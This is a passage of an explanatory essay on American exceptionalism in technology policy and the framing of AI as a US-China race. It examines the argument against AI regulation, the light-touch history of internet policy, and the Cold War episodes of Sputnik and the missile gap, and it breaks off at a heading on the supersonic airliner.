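# American exceptionalism in technology policy and the framing of AI as a race between the United States and China

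## What American exceptionalism and the AI race framing mean

American exceptionalism is the belief that the United States is fundamentally different from other countries, and it often implies that the country has a right or a duty to lead them. American politicians and company executives have long applied this belief to technology. Since about 2017, many of them have combined it with the claim that the United States and China are racing to develop artificial intelligence (AI) and that one of the two will win. This combination has become a leading argument against regulating AI. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Donald Trump on technology, gave a typical version in January 2026, when he worried that the country could lose the race with 1,200 different AI laws in the states (Fortune, 2026).

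### Two senses of one phrase

*Theorizing American Exceptionalism* (Jouet, 2025) distinguishes two definitions of American exceptionalism, one comparative and one ideological.

In the comparative sense, American exceptionalism means that the United States differs measurably from other countries, usually other rich democracies, in some particular respect. The political scientist Seymour Martin Lipset, who used the phrase this way, warned that it "does not mean better". Criminologists, for example, call American imprisonment rates exceptional, and the country has more guns per person than any other.

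In the ideological sense, American exceptionalism is the belief that the United States is superior, is an example to others, or has a mission. The sociologist Daniel Bell thought the phrase always had this meaning when applied to American history, and linked it to the image of a "city upon a hill" from a sermon that the Puritan John Winthrop gave in 1630. According to Jouet, the sermon became a prominent national origin story only during the Cold War and the Reagan years. The British, French, Germans and Russians have all had similar ideas about themselves.

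Statistics can settle whether American imprisonment is unusual, but not whether America has a mission. Still, the ideology of exceptionalism can help produce measurable differences between America and other countries. Jouet gives the example of guns. Some Americans believe that God made their country freer than others, and this belief supports the claim to an unrestrained right to bear arms, which may help keep American gun law unlike any other country's.

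The phrase "American exceptionalism" began as a reproach among Communists. Marxist theory held that violent class conflict awaited every capitalist country. In November 1928 Jay Lovestone, who led the American Communist Party, wrote that the United States had "specific conditions" and was not yet part of the decisive struggle under way in other advanced capitalist countries. Two of Lovestone's opponents attacked "this American 'exceptionalism'" in the *Daily Worker*, the party's newspaper, on 29 January 1929. The Oxford English Dictionary's entry for "exceptionalism", reproduced by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2011), cites both passages.

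Language Log's *Did Stalin really coin "American exceptionalism"?* points out that the term was already in use when Lovestone's delegation reached Moscow on 27 April 1929, so Stalin could not have coined it at a stormy meeting with Lovestone there, as many accounts claim he did. Stalin did attack the idea. In *Stalin's Speeches on the CPUSA* (1929), he told both factions of the American party that they exaggerated the peculiarities of American capitalism and overlooked the features it shared with capitalism everywhere.

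Lovestone's claim was therefore comparative, and hardly a boast, since he wanted a revolution. Historians took up the question after the Second World War to explain how the United States had escaped the bloodshed of twentieth-century Europe. The patriotic sense became common in politics only during Barack Obama's presidency, when opponents accused him of lacking faith in American exceptionalism.

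### Technological exceptionalism

In technology policy, American exceptionalism is the belief that American institutions produce innovation as no others do, and that American technology should therefore lead and governments should regulate it lightly. Whether American institutions produce more innovation is a comparative question that data can help answer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the United States attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and China $9.3 billion. These figures measure money going in, and they leave open how much of the credit belongs to American institutions. That America should lead and that its companies should be free of restraint are claims about what should happen, which no investment figure can establish. Trump's executive order of December 2025 tied these two claims together by making global dominance in AI depend on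 companies that are "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", as quoted in Fortune.

Electric cars show how the claim that American institutions foster innovation can be true even if the claim that innovation requires regulatory restraint is false. Tesla began as an American start-up and became one of the world's leading makers of electric cars, which is fair evidence for American institutions. But it grew in a market where governments limited exhaust emissions. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, credits environmental standards with creating Tesla. That is hard to prove, but emissions limits do make a car without an exhaust more valuable, so a company can owe much to American capital and engineering without having needed freedom from rules. Abiri also credits such standards with creating BYD, Tesla's Chinese competitor, which is a reason not to attribute the industry's success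 to America alone.

### How AI became a race

The race framing describes AI development as a contest that either the United States or China will win. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. According to the Asia Society, more than 280 million people in China watched, while most Americans barely noticed. In *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, the defense analyst Allen called the match China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that startled the United States in 1957.

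China's government issued a national plan for AI in July 2017. That November Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, told a Washington audience that under the plan China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. But he disliked the term "arms race", according to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017). In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal panel led by Schmidt, warned in its *Final Report* that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade.

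In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched or beat OpenAI's o1 on several important tests. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek put the development cost at under $6 million, though Abiri thinks the full cost was probably much higher. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". According to *The real DeepSeek revelation* (Albergotti, 2025), OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, had already compared DeepSeek's success to Sputnik before R1 came out. American stocks lost $1 trillion in value, and Trump spoke of a "wake-up call".

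### The China argument

The people who first raised the alarm wanted the government to do more. In 2017, Schmidt asked for research funding and easier immigration. Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now* (2017) reported that Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, proposed a free education for promising AI students who would then serve in a reserve corps. Four years later the two men led the commission, and in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* they called for $40 billion of federal money for AI research and dismissed "abstract criticism of industrial policy". The commission also wanted tighter export controls (legal limits on selling goods abroad), mainly on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

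Sacks drew the opposite lesson from the race. He thought R1 proved that Trump had been right to rescind President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks wrote that the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard for whether China would do the same "(Obviously not.)", as Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* reported. He argued for hands-off regulation again in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that beat American frontier models (those among the most capable at the time) on several benchmarks, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

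The China argument is that the United States should reject a given rule because the rule would let China overtake it. The full argument has five premises, but few people who use it spell them out.

1. The two countries compete for the same prize.
2. The American lead is valuable and can be lost.
3. Regulation slows American developers appreciably.
4. China would not slow in turn.
5. Losing the lead would be worse than the harms the rule prevents.

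In his remark about R1, Sacks gives the third and fourth premises and assumes the others. But the conclusion needs all of them, and any one could be false even if the others are true.

The prize in an AI race could be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or it could be the world market for AI products. If one country is pursuing AGI and the other mainly wants to use existing AI in its factories, progress by one does not necessarily defeat the other. Even when both want the same prize, a rival's success can bring some benefit. Trump called DeepSeek's cheaper method "a positive" and hoped that American companies could find the same solution instead of spending billions, according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025).

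The lead is the number of months the best Chinese models need to match the best American ones. The premise about this lead contains a tension, because the lead must be fragile enough for a regulation to erase it but durable enough to be worth protecting. Abiri argues that if rivals can catch up within months whatever Washington does, developing AI faster without regulation gains very little. A defender can answer that a few months might be enough if the leader can use them to do something a rival cannot later undo.

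Whether regulation slows developers depends on the regulation. A duty to publish a safety plan and a duty to get a license before training a model would delay them by very different amounts, so an estimate for one doesn't apply to the other. Sacks's complaint about 1,200 state laws concerns their combined burden. In a 2025 submission that Abiri quotes, Google proposed addressing that problem for frontier models through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Preemption would replace the differing state laws even if the federal law were strict, so the complaint supports having one set of rules but doesn't by itself support having very few.

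Sacks's "obviously not" is also too quick. China does regulate generative AI. Its 2023 measures require companies to file their algorithms and undergo security assessments, although Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft, as Abiri describes. But the argument depends on a prediction of how China would respond if the United States slowed down, and rules that Beijing adopted for its own reasons are weak evidence about that in either direction.

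The last premise compares two harms, and as people usually state it the comparison is incomplete. Let *L* be the damage from losing the lead, *H* the harm that the rule prevents, and *p* the amount by which the rule raises the probability of losing the lead. The case against the rule, on these considerations alone, holds only if

*p* × *L* > *H*.

Even if losing the AI lead to China would be worse than the harm a rule prevents, the rule can still be worth having. Suppose that losing the lead would be ten times as bad as that harm, and that the rule raises the chance of losing it by one percentage point. The expected loss from the rule is then a tenth of the harm it prevents. The claims that regulation slows American developers and that China would not slow in turn matter because they determine how much the rule raises the chance of losing the lead.

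Someone can accept the rivalry with China and still reject the conclusion that the United States needs fewer rules for AI. Many Democrats in Congress want to beat China and think well-designed guardrails would help, which implies that regulation need not slow developers. Others may accept that regulation causes delay but judge the harm it would prevent to be worse. Export controls complicate the argument that the race justifies fewer rules in general, because they restrict what American companies may sell and their supporters cite the race to defend them. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, expected new restrictions to reduce its sales by $8 billion in one quarter of 2025.

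Defenders of the China argument can strengthen it most by arguing that *L* is enormous. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some policymakers in Washington began to believe that AGI was near and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the spread of this belief. (Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the research organizations in the story.) If the belief is right, even a small *p* matters a lot. But a technology that powerful could also do far more damage when it goes wrong, so *H* may also be larger for any rule that makes such damage less likely.

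Trump's advisers have mostly not made this argument. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks has described winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. That would be worth a great deal of money, but losing some of that business to China would be a familiar commercial setback, so *L* is much smaller than it would be in a race for lasting dominance.

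## The belief that America leads because it regulates lightly

Light-touch regulation means making few rules in advance and relying mainly on courts, markets and existing law to deal with harms. Many people in American technology policy believe this approach made the United States dominant on the internet, and they want to repeat it with AI. If they are right about the internet, its history is their best precedent for the claim that regulation would slow American AI developers.

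### From Section 230 to the Clinton Framework

Section 230, the most famous light-touch law, began as part of an attempt at strict regulation. In February 1996 Congress passed the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send or display indecent material to minors online. Two members of the House, the Republican Chris Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 of the act to address whether an online service is liable for what its users post.

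The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, explains in *Restoring US Leadership on Digital Policy* that two court decisions had made it safest for those services not to remove any posts. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the court treated a service that exercised no control over posts as a distributor, which was not liable for them. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), another court treated a service that removed offensive posts as a publisher, which could be liable for the ones it missed.

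Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, protects online services in two ways. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else, and a service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. If a customer posts a false and damaging review of a restaurant, the restaurant can sue the customer but generally not the review site. The site remains responsible for anything it helps to create. Section 230 also leaves federal criminal law, intellectual property law and communications privacy law in force, and in 2018 Congress added exceptions for sex trafficking. But it overrides state laws that conflict with it, which makes it an early example of the preemption Google has requested for frontier AI models.

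In the same section, Congress found that the internet had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation" and made it national policy to keep the online market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Congress adopted this theory of economic growth when Amazon had been selling books for less than a year and Google did not exist, before most of the success that people now cite as proof of it.

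The Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecency the next year in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997). Seven justices held that the ban violated the First Amendment because it suppressed a large amount of speech that adults have a right to send and receive. Earlier cases had allowed the government to regulate broadcasting, partly because frequencies were scarce, but the internet had no such scarcity. The government also argued that indecent material was driving people away from the internet and that regulation would help it grow. The justices found this "singularly unpersuasive", since the internet was already growing very fast. But *Reno* is a ruling about speech, and the justices did not decide how far Congress could regulate the privacy practices, security or market power of internet companies.

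Five days later, on 1 July 1997, the Clinton White House published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which the presidential adviser Ira Magaziner had drafted. It contained five principles:

1. Private companies should take the lead in developing online commerce.
2. Governments should not burden online trade with unnecessary rules, taxes or tariffs.
3. Where governments must act, they should aim for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple" legal environment.
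4. Governments should recognize the unique qualities of the internet and not assume that rules made for telephones and television fit it.
5. Governments should promote electronic commerce globally, with consistent principles across borders.

President Bill Clinton directed federal agencies to follow these principles, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997). Congress supported this approach in 1998 by banning new taxes aimed specifically at the internet. The main exception was copyright, for which the administration wanted strong legal protection.

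The administration thought the internet was exceptional, and it recommended light rules to every country. None of the five principles depends on the United States being exceptional. The patriotic version of the argument, that light regulation is an American virtue, made more sense once the largest internet companies were American.

American values did not make the policy inevitable either, and the people who wanted to leave online services alone could have lost the argument. Kevin Werbach, who edited the Framework, recalls the alternatives in *An Endless Spiral of Connectivity?* (Werbach, 2020). The Clinton administration was also pushing for government access to encrypted messages, and telephone companies wanted to charge internet users by the minute.

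### Permissionless innovation and internet freedom

Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, turned this approach into a general doctrine in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they arise, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. The rival precautionary principle may require developers to show that a technology is safe enough before they release it. The two doctrines differ mainly over who bears the burden of proof when a technology's effects are still unknown.

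*The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* (2024), from the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, applies permissionless innovation to AI. The institute wants anyone who opposes a new AI system to bear the burden of proof. It opposes licenses and new regulatory agencies for AI, would leave problems to courts and existing law, and wants Congress to preempt costly state rules. One reason it gives is competition from China.

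Permissionless innovation depends on courts to deal with harm after it happens, but Section 230 keeps many such cases out of court. Someone defamed by a stranger on a social network can sue the stranger, who may be anonymous or have no money, but usually can't sue the network. American internet companies therefore grew up with less legal responsibility than the doctrine calls for. If that protection was essential to their success, the internet is poor evidence that ordinary lawsuits are a workable substitute for regulation.

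American governments also promoted the model abroad, under the name of internet freedom. *The Failure of Internet Freedom* (Goldsmith, 2018) identifies two principles in this policy, that governments should not regulate online commerce and that they should not censor the internet. At first the US government did little about censorship because it expected censorship to fail. In 2000 Clinton compared China's attempts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall, and Magaziner thought the internet would make dictatorship impossible in the long run.

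Later presidents put money into the effort. George W. Bush's State Department set up a task force on internet freedom in 2006, and the Obama administration spent at least $105 million on programs that included tools for evading censors. In January 2010 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton warned that countries restricting information risked cutting themselves off from the progress of the next century. By then the policy combined a moral claim that people everywhere should have American-style free speech online with an economic prediction that countries without it would fall behind.

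In *Digital Empires* (2023), the legal scholar Anu Bradford compares the American approach to technology with those of China and Europe. She calls the American model market-driven because it leaves innovation to companies and gives the government a small role. In the state-driven Chinese model, the government uses technology to make the country richer and keep the Communist Party in control. In the rights-driven European model, governments are responsible for protecting individual rights, democracy and fair markets from powerful companies. These models describe tendencies and have exceptions. The Clinton administration wanted strict rules on copyright, for instance, and China has left much of its online commerce fairly free.

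### Did light rules make American companies dominant?

Defenders of light-touch regulation point to the success of American companies. R Street counts 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies as American and says it is difficult to name a major European one. *Commemorating 20 Years of Grade-A Internet Policy* (Hagemann 2017), written for the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, calls the Framework probably the finest policy document of any American presidency. It argues that Europe's more prescriptive rules had made it hard for new companies to enter the market. R Street adds that uncertainty about regulation drove many of Europe's best innovators and investors to the United States.

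ITIF gives a more specific explanation, that Section 230 makes social networks, marketplaces and review sites cheaper to run by sparing companies the cost of many lawsuits. This is the most convincing part of the defenders' case. A site with millions of posts cannot check each one for defamation, and without Section 230 it might have had to choose between removing nothing and carrying far fewer posts. But this explains the success of Facebook and YouTube, which consist largely of what their users post, much better than that of Apple and Microsoft, which date from the 1970s and made their fortunes mainly by selling devices and software.

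The Framework could have helped the United States keep its lead online, but it came too late to have created that lead, which weakens the larger claim. In 1996 the country already had about 60% of the computers that stored and relayed information on the internet. By 1997, Werbach writes, it had the vast majority of the world's internet users and virtually all the significant commercial online companies.

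Public money helped to create the internet, which grew out of ARPANET, a network the American military started in 1969 to connect computers at military sites, defense contractors and universities. The Clinton administration acknowledged in the Framework that government had helped finance the early internet, and in the same year it announced further grants for network research, as The Wilson Quarterly recounts. A defender of light regulation can accept this and still reasonably hold that the government should pay for research and then leave commerce alone, but that position attributes American success to public spending as well as to restraint.

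The history of the telephone network is harder to reconcile with the light-touch story. In the 1950s and 1960s AT&T's Bell System controlled most American telephone service and barred customers from attaching other companies' equipment. It even objected to the Hush-a-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, sided with AT&T until a court overruled it in 1956. In 1968 the FCC rejected AT&T's objections to the Carterfone, which linked telephones to two-way radios. It later let customers attach any device that met technical standards, so anyone could plug a modem into a telephone line.

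The FCC decided in 1971 not to regulate data processing as it regulated telephone service. In *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet*, Oxman (1999), a lawyer at the agency, credits this restraint with helping the internet to flourish, but also credits the rules that kept telephone lines open and affordable. The FCC exempted online services from the access charges that long-distance telephone companies paid, and by 1999 hundreds of providers were selling unlimited dial-up access for less than $20 a month.

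In *The FCC and the “Pre-Internet”*, the law professor John Blevins (2016) argues that the internet's growth depended on years of aggressive regulation of the telephone network, which required carriers to accept new competitors and to let customers share and resell their lines. In his account, the government left the new online services alone but stopped the telephone monopoly from stifling them. Werbach (2005), in *The Federal Computer Commission*, likewise calls the unregulated computer industry a myth, although he had helped to write the Framework.

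Yoo (2017) finds in *An Unsung Success Story* that the FCC often protected established companies until courts stopped it, and that prices fell mostly because rivals built their own networks, not because the agency made companies share theirs. But the competition he describes also owed a lot to government. He credits the rise of competitive long-distance service mainly to the court order that broke up AT&T after a Justice Department antitrust suit. A 1956 antitrust settlement had also kept AT&T out of the computer business. Yoo's history is therefore a good argument against detailed agency rules, but it gives little support for leaving dominant companies alone.

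Europe is the usual comparison, but it differed from the United States in much more than its rules for online companies. *Self-Colonizing eEurope* (Schulte, 2009) describes how European governments first tried to develop the internet through subsidized national telephone companies. France's state telephone company ran an online service called Minitel and gave subscribers free terminals. By the early 1990s there were 6.5 million terminals, about one for every ten people. This put the country online early, but on a national system that France began to abandon in 1997. From 2000 the European Union moved toward American-style policies of competition and private enterprise, but still produced few internet giants. That counts against the idea that light regulation is enough, though American companies had a head start by 2000 and Europe kept stricter privacy rules.

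Bradford, who has also called the choice between regulation and innovation a "false choice", attributes Europe's lag largely to causes other than regulation. An American start-up can reach hundreds of millions of customers in one language, while a Portuguese one soon has to deal with foreign languages and different national laws. The United States has also attracted talented immigrants and has more venture capital, which is money from investors who buy shares in many risky young companies and expect most of them to fail. Google benefited from several of these advantages. Sergey Brin, born in Moscow, developed its search engine with Larry Page at Stanford University while the National Science Foundation supported their research.

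Defenders can answer that light rules attract venture capital, which would make that capital partly a result of American policy. This is probably partly true, but it would not explain the single language or the research grants. All these advantages were present together, and nobody can rerun the 1990s with different rules, so their effects are hard to separate. The history supports the claim that light rules for online services helped companies grow, but they grew on a network that public money had developed and that regulators and courts had forced open. That history doesn't show that the United States leads in technology because its government stays out of the way.

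China is a further test of this belief, because it built large internet companies without American freedoms. At a Senate hearing in April 2018, Senator Dan Sullivan, a Republican from Alaska, asked Mark Zuckerberg to agree that Facebook's rise from a college dorm room could have happened "only in America". Zuckerberg answered "mostly in America". When Sullivan suggested that it could not have happened in China, Zuckerberg replied that China had some very strong internet companies.

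Zuckerberg was right about the companies. Goldsmith lists Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Xiaomi among the largest internet firms in the world, and all of them grew under censorship. Their success disproves Hillary Clinton's prediction much more clearly than the case for light commercial rules, because Beijing combined strict political control with considerable commercial freedom. It also protected Chinese companies from their strongest competitors by blocking Google and Facebook.

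### The failure of internet freedom

Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who served in the Bush administration, gives the internet freedom policy significant credit for the growth of global online commerce. He thinks it failed at nearly everything else. China learned to filter foreign sites and suppress the organized speech that the Communist Party feared most. Arab governments recovered from the uprisings of 2010 and 2011 by learning to censor and watch their opponents online. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the National Security Agency was spying on foreign networks, partly by demanding data from American companies. Many governments concluded that the United States had used talk of a free internet as a cover for its own control.

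Even R Street, which wants to revive the policy of the 1990s, concedes that Magaziner was wrong to think censorship would become impossible. The disagreement is over what happened inside the United States. Goldsmith blames light regulation for much of the country's poor cybersecurity. When criminals exploit an insecure product, the software company that sold it does not pay most of the cost, so it has too little reason to fix the product unless the law gives it one. He also argues that American openness made it easier for Russia to interfere in the 2016 election. The argument about software is stronger, because it identifies a cost that the market leaves out. Russian agents got into Democratic Party email accounts with simple phishing emails, and it is uncertain which regulation would have stopped them.

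The law professor David Pozen, introducing Goldsmith's work for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2018, suggested that the policy may have failed abroad partly because its commercial success made American companies so powerful that foreign governments felt they had to resist. If he is right, a country's companies may struggle to keep both dominance and light regulation abroad, because the more they dominate foreign markets, the more reason foreign governments have to regulate them.

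Goldsmith and another law professor, Andrew Keane Woods, went much further in 2020. Townhall's *Law Professors for 'Speech Control'* (2020) quotes them as writing in *The Atlantic* that China had been largely right, and the United States largely wrong, about whether to control the network. Turley's *“China Was Right”?* (2022) reports that Goldsmith later denied that this was a call for censorship. In Congress, Section 230 has critics in both parties. A draft published by the office of Senator Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would remove its main protection for speech that a company was paid to carry, which would expose companies to lawsuits over the advertisements that provide much of their income.

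## Earlier contests with the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan

Before AI, Americans had feared several times that a foreign rival was overtaking them in an important technology. In the late 1950s they worried about Soviet satellites and missiles, in the 1960s about a British and French airliner, and in the 1980s about Japanese computers and chips. Historians now know roughly how strong each rival was, so these cases show how accurate the fears were and what the government did because of them. Four famous episodes can't establish a general rule, but they are the best available evidence of what happens when a country treats a technology as a national race.

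### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It weighed 183 pounds, circled the Earth every 96 minutes and did little except transmit beeps. The first satellite planned for the American program, Project Vanguard, weighed 3.5 pounds. Launius describes the American reaction as hysteria in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*. The rocket was more alarming than the satellite, since a rocket that could reach orbit might also carry a hydrogen bomb to an American city. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, announced that the Russians had "the ultimate weapon", according to a NASA history. Soviet leaders showed little enthusiasm for the launch, according to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (2007).

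Six days after Sputnik's launch, Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles told President Dwight Eisenhower that Soviet rocketry was even more advanced than American officials had thought. But the minutes of that meeting of the National Security Council (1957) also contain reasons for calm. Intelligence agencies had estimated a year earlier that the Soviets could launch a satellite from about November 1957. The United States had kept its own satellite program separate from its military missiles to avoid delaying the missiles, and had never made being first a major objective. Quarles even saw an advantage in coming second, because Sputnik had passed over almost every country without a protest. This helped establish that satellites could fly over foreign territory, which the United States wanted to do with spy satellites.

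Vanguard's rocket exploded on the launch pad in December. The Army then used one of its own rockets to put Explorer 1 into orbit on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. Launius writes that Sputnik had created "an illusion of a technological gap". The gap was an illusion for American science as a whole, but the Soviet lead in heavy rockets was real and lasted several years. In April 1961 it allowed the Soviet Union to send the first person into space.

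Eisenhower tried to reassure the country by saying that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air", but many people concluded he was out of touch. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate Democratic leader, was sincerely alarmed but also saw an issue that could help his party and his career. At the council meeting, Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, had warned against drawing all American science into a race to do everything before the Russians. Arthur Larson, who ran the government's overseas information agency, wondered whether the United States should plan to win the next contest, perhaps by reaching the moon. Eisenhower sided with Bronk, but within four years the country had adopted Larson's idea.

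The US government responded to Sputnik mainly by creating institutions and spending money. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to manage military space projects. ARPA soon lost most of that work and turned to other projects, including ARPANET, the internet's forerunner. NASA opened in October, less than a year after Sputnik.

In September 1958 Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. The Senate had resisted federal aid to education for decades, according to STS Infrastructures' *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act*. The bill's supporters overcame this resistance partly by changing its name. After Sputnik's launch, a Senate clerk, Stewart McClure, suggested presenting an education bill as a defense measure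 to improve its chances, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The number of college students rose from 3.6 million in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970. A Senate history reposted by Time.Graphics credits the act's loans with making college possible for many of these students, though the children of the postwar baby boom were also reaching college age.

Federal research spending also rose, but Sputnik explains less of the increase than is often assumed. *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, puts federal spending on research and development at 0.71% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1953, 1.31% in 1957 and 1.86% at its peak in 1964. Slightly more than half of the growth between 1953 and 1964 had therefore come by 1957, before Sputnik could have affected the budget much. The Cold War was already pushing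 spending up, and Sputnik probably helped the rise continue.

Much of the later money went to the moon program, which President John F. Kennedy announced in May 1961. NASA's budget grew from $744 million that year to $5.9 billion in 1966, or 4.4% of all federal spending. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, found that this money had only modest economic effects in American manufacturing, although people who want a new "moonshot" often assume that it made the whole economy more productive.

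Such a study is difficult because NASA hired companies that were already good at the relevant work and might have grown anyway. Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify the technologies a space program needed. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find the counties and industries that already specialized in those technologies, and compared their growth with growth elsewhere between 1947 and 1992. Because they based the selection on Soviet technology, NASA's choices could not bias it.

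Kantor said in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that the industries that received the money expanded by 35% to 50%. But the gains did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighboring counties, and the companies that grew did not become much more productive. Each dollar of spending raised output by about 30 cents. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for ordinary government spending. The effects were not much larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s, so the economy does not seem to have needed more time to absorb the new technology.

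The 30-cent figure is uncertain. An earlier draft of *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) estimated $1.60, close to other estimates for government spending at the time. Neither version found benefits spreading to neighboring firms. Both left out the effects of NASA's spending at universities and its own research centers, and any benefits outside manufacturing, so they probably missed some of the gains. The estimates cover contracts for building spacecraft, so they are weak evidence about the effects of student loans or ARPA's work on computers. Kantor thinks the moon program mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development. Whalley suggests judging it by how much Americans valued the July 1969 moon landing.

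### The missile gap

Sputnik also convinced many Americans that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. With that lead, the Soviets might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to strike back. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) contains the main forecasts. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), an estimate published in Foreign Relations of the United States, gives the number of launchers the Soviets had actually built for their first ICBM.

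| Date of estimate | Estimated Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles by some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |
| October 1963, looking back | 4 launchers at one base for the first type of ICBM |

The missile gap actually favored the United States. The first American ICBM became operational in September 1959, and the Soviet Union had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The first Soviet ICBM was so large and awkward that the Soviet Union decided in about 1958 to build very few and wait for a better one.

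The estimate of 500 Soviet ICBMs had a poor basis. American intelligence had earlier predicted that the Soviet Union would build 500 long-range bombers, but the Soviets had not built that many. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that Air Force intelligence essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number. Analysts knew what Soviet factories might be able to produce but had almost no evidence of what they were producing. They also reasoned that a failure to find missiles did not prove there were none. This was sensible for a closed country as large as the Soviet Union, but it meant that finding nothing could hardly ever lower the estimate. British analysts used very similar raw intelligence and estimated the Soviet ICBM program more accurately, so the Americans' assumptions were probably part of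 the problem.

A dispute in the summer of 1958 could have exposed the error. The CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, thought a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use, so he concluded that the CIA must have missed many. He could equally well have inferred that the Soviets were nowhere near deploying hundreds of missiles, which turned out to be correct.

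Lanphier took his complaint to Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator with presidential ambitions who had once run the Air Force. Both had something to gain from a high estimate of the Soviet force, which would help Convair sell missiles and make the Republican administration look negligent. The Air Force consistently gave higher estimates than the CIA and wanted a very large missile force of its own. Kennedy used the gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, benefited too, and boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He later told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

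The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had an interest in low estimates of Soviet missile numbers. They forecast about 50 missiles by mid-1961, while the Air Force forecast about 200 launchers. Many officials dismissed the low figures as self-serving, although they were the closest to the truth. An estimate can be right even if it serves its author's interests, so knowing who gains from it is a reason to look for independent evidence but can't replace that evidence.

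Photographs from U-2 spy planes made Eisenhower doubt the missile gap, but he would not reveal the secret flights to answer his critics. The planes had also covered too little of the Soviet Union to settle the matter. Better evidence came from Corona, a secret photographic satellite. Its first successful mission, in August 1960, produced more usable pictures of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. By the following summer, analysts could see that many suspected missile bases were not missile bases and that others were still under construction. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

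In September 1961 the US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. One reason it gave, in the estimate published in Foreign Relations of the United States as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), was that Moscow's aggressive foreign policy indicated it had the missiles to back it up.

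The gap had helped to justify an American buildup that continued after the gap disappeared. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen programs for attacking the Soviet Union, and by 1967 it had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. That year Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that with better information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed such a large arsenal.

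People who worry about rivals can point out that American analysts, after greatly overestimating the Soviet missile force, went on to underestimate it. In 1963 they predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1969, and by the end of the decade it had more than 1,000. The American buildup probably gave Moscow one reason to expand, but anyone who concluded from the 1961 photographs that the Soviet Union would never be a serious competitor in missiles would have been wrong.

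### The supersonic airliner

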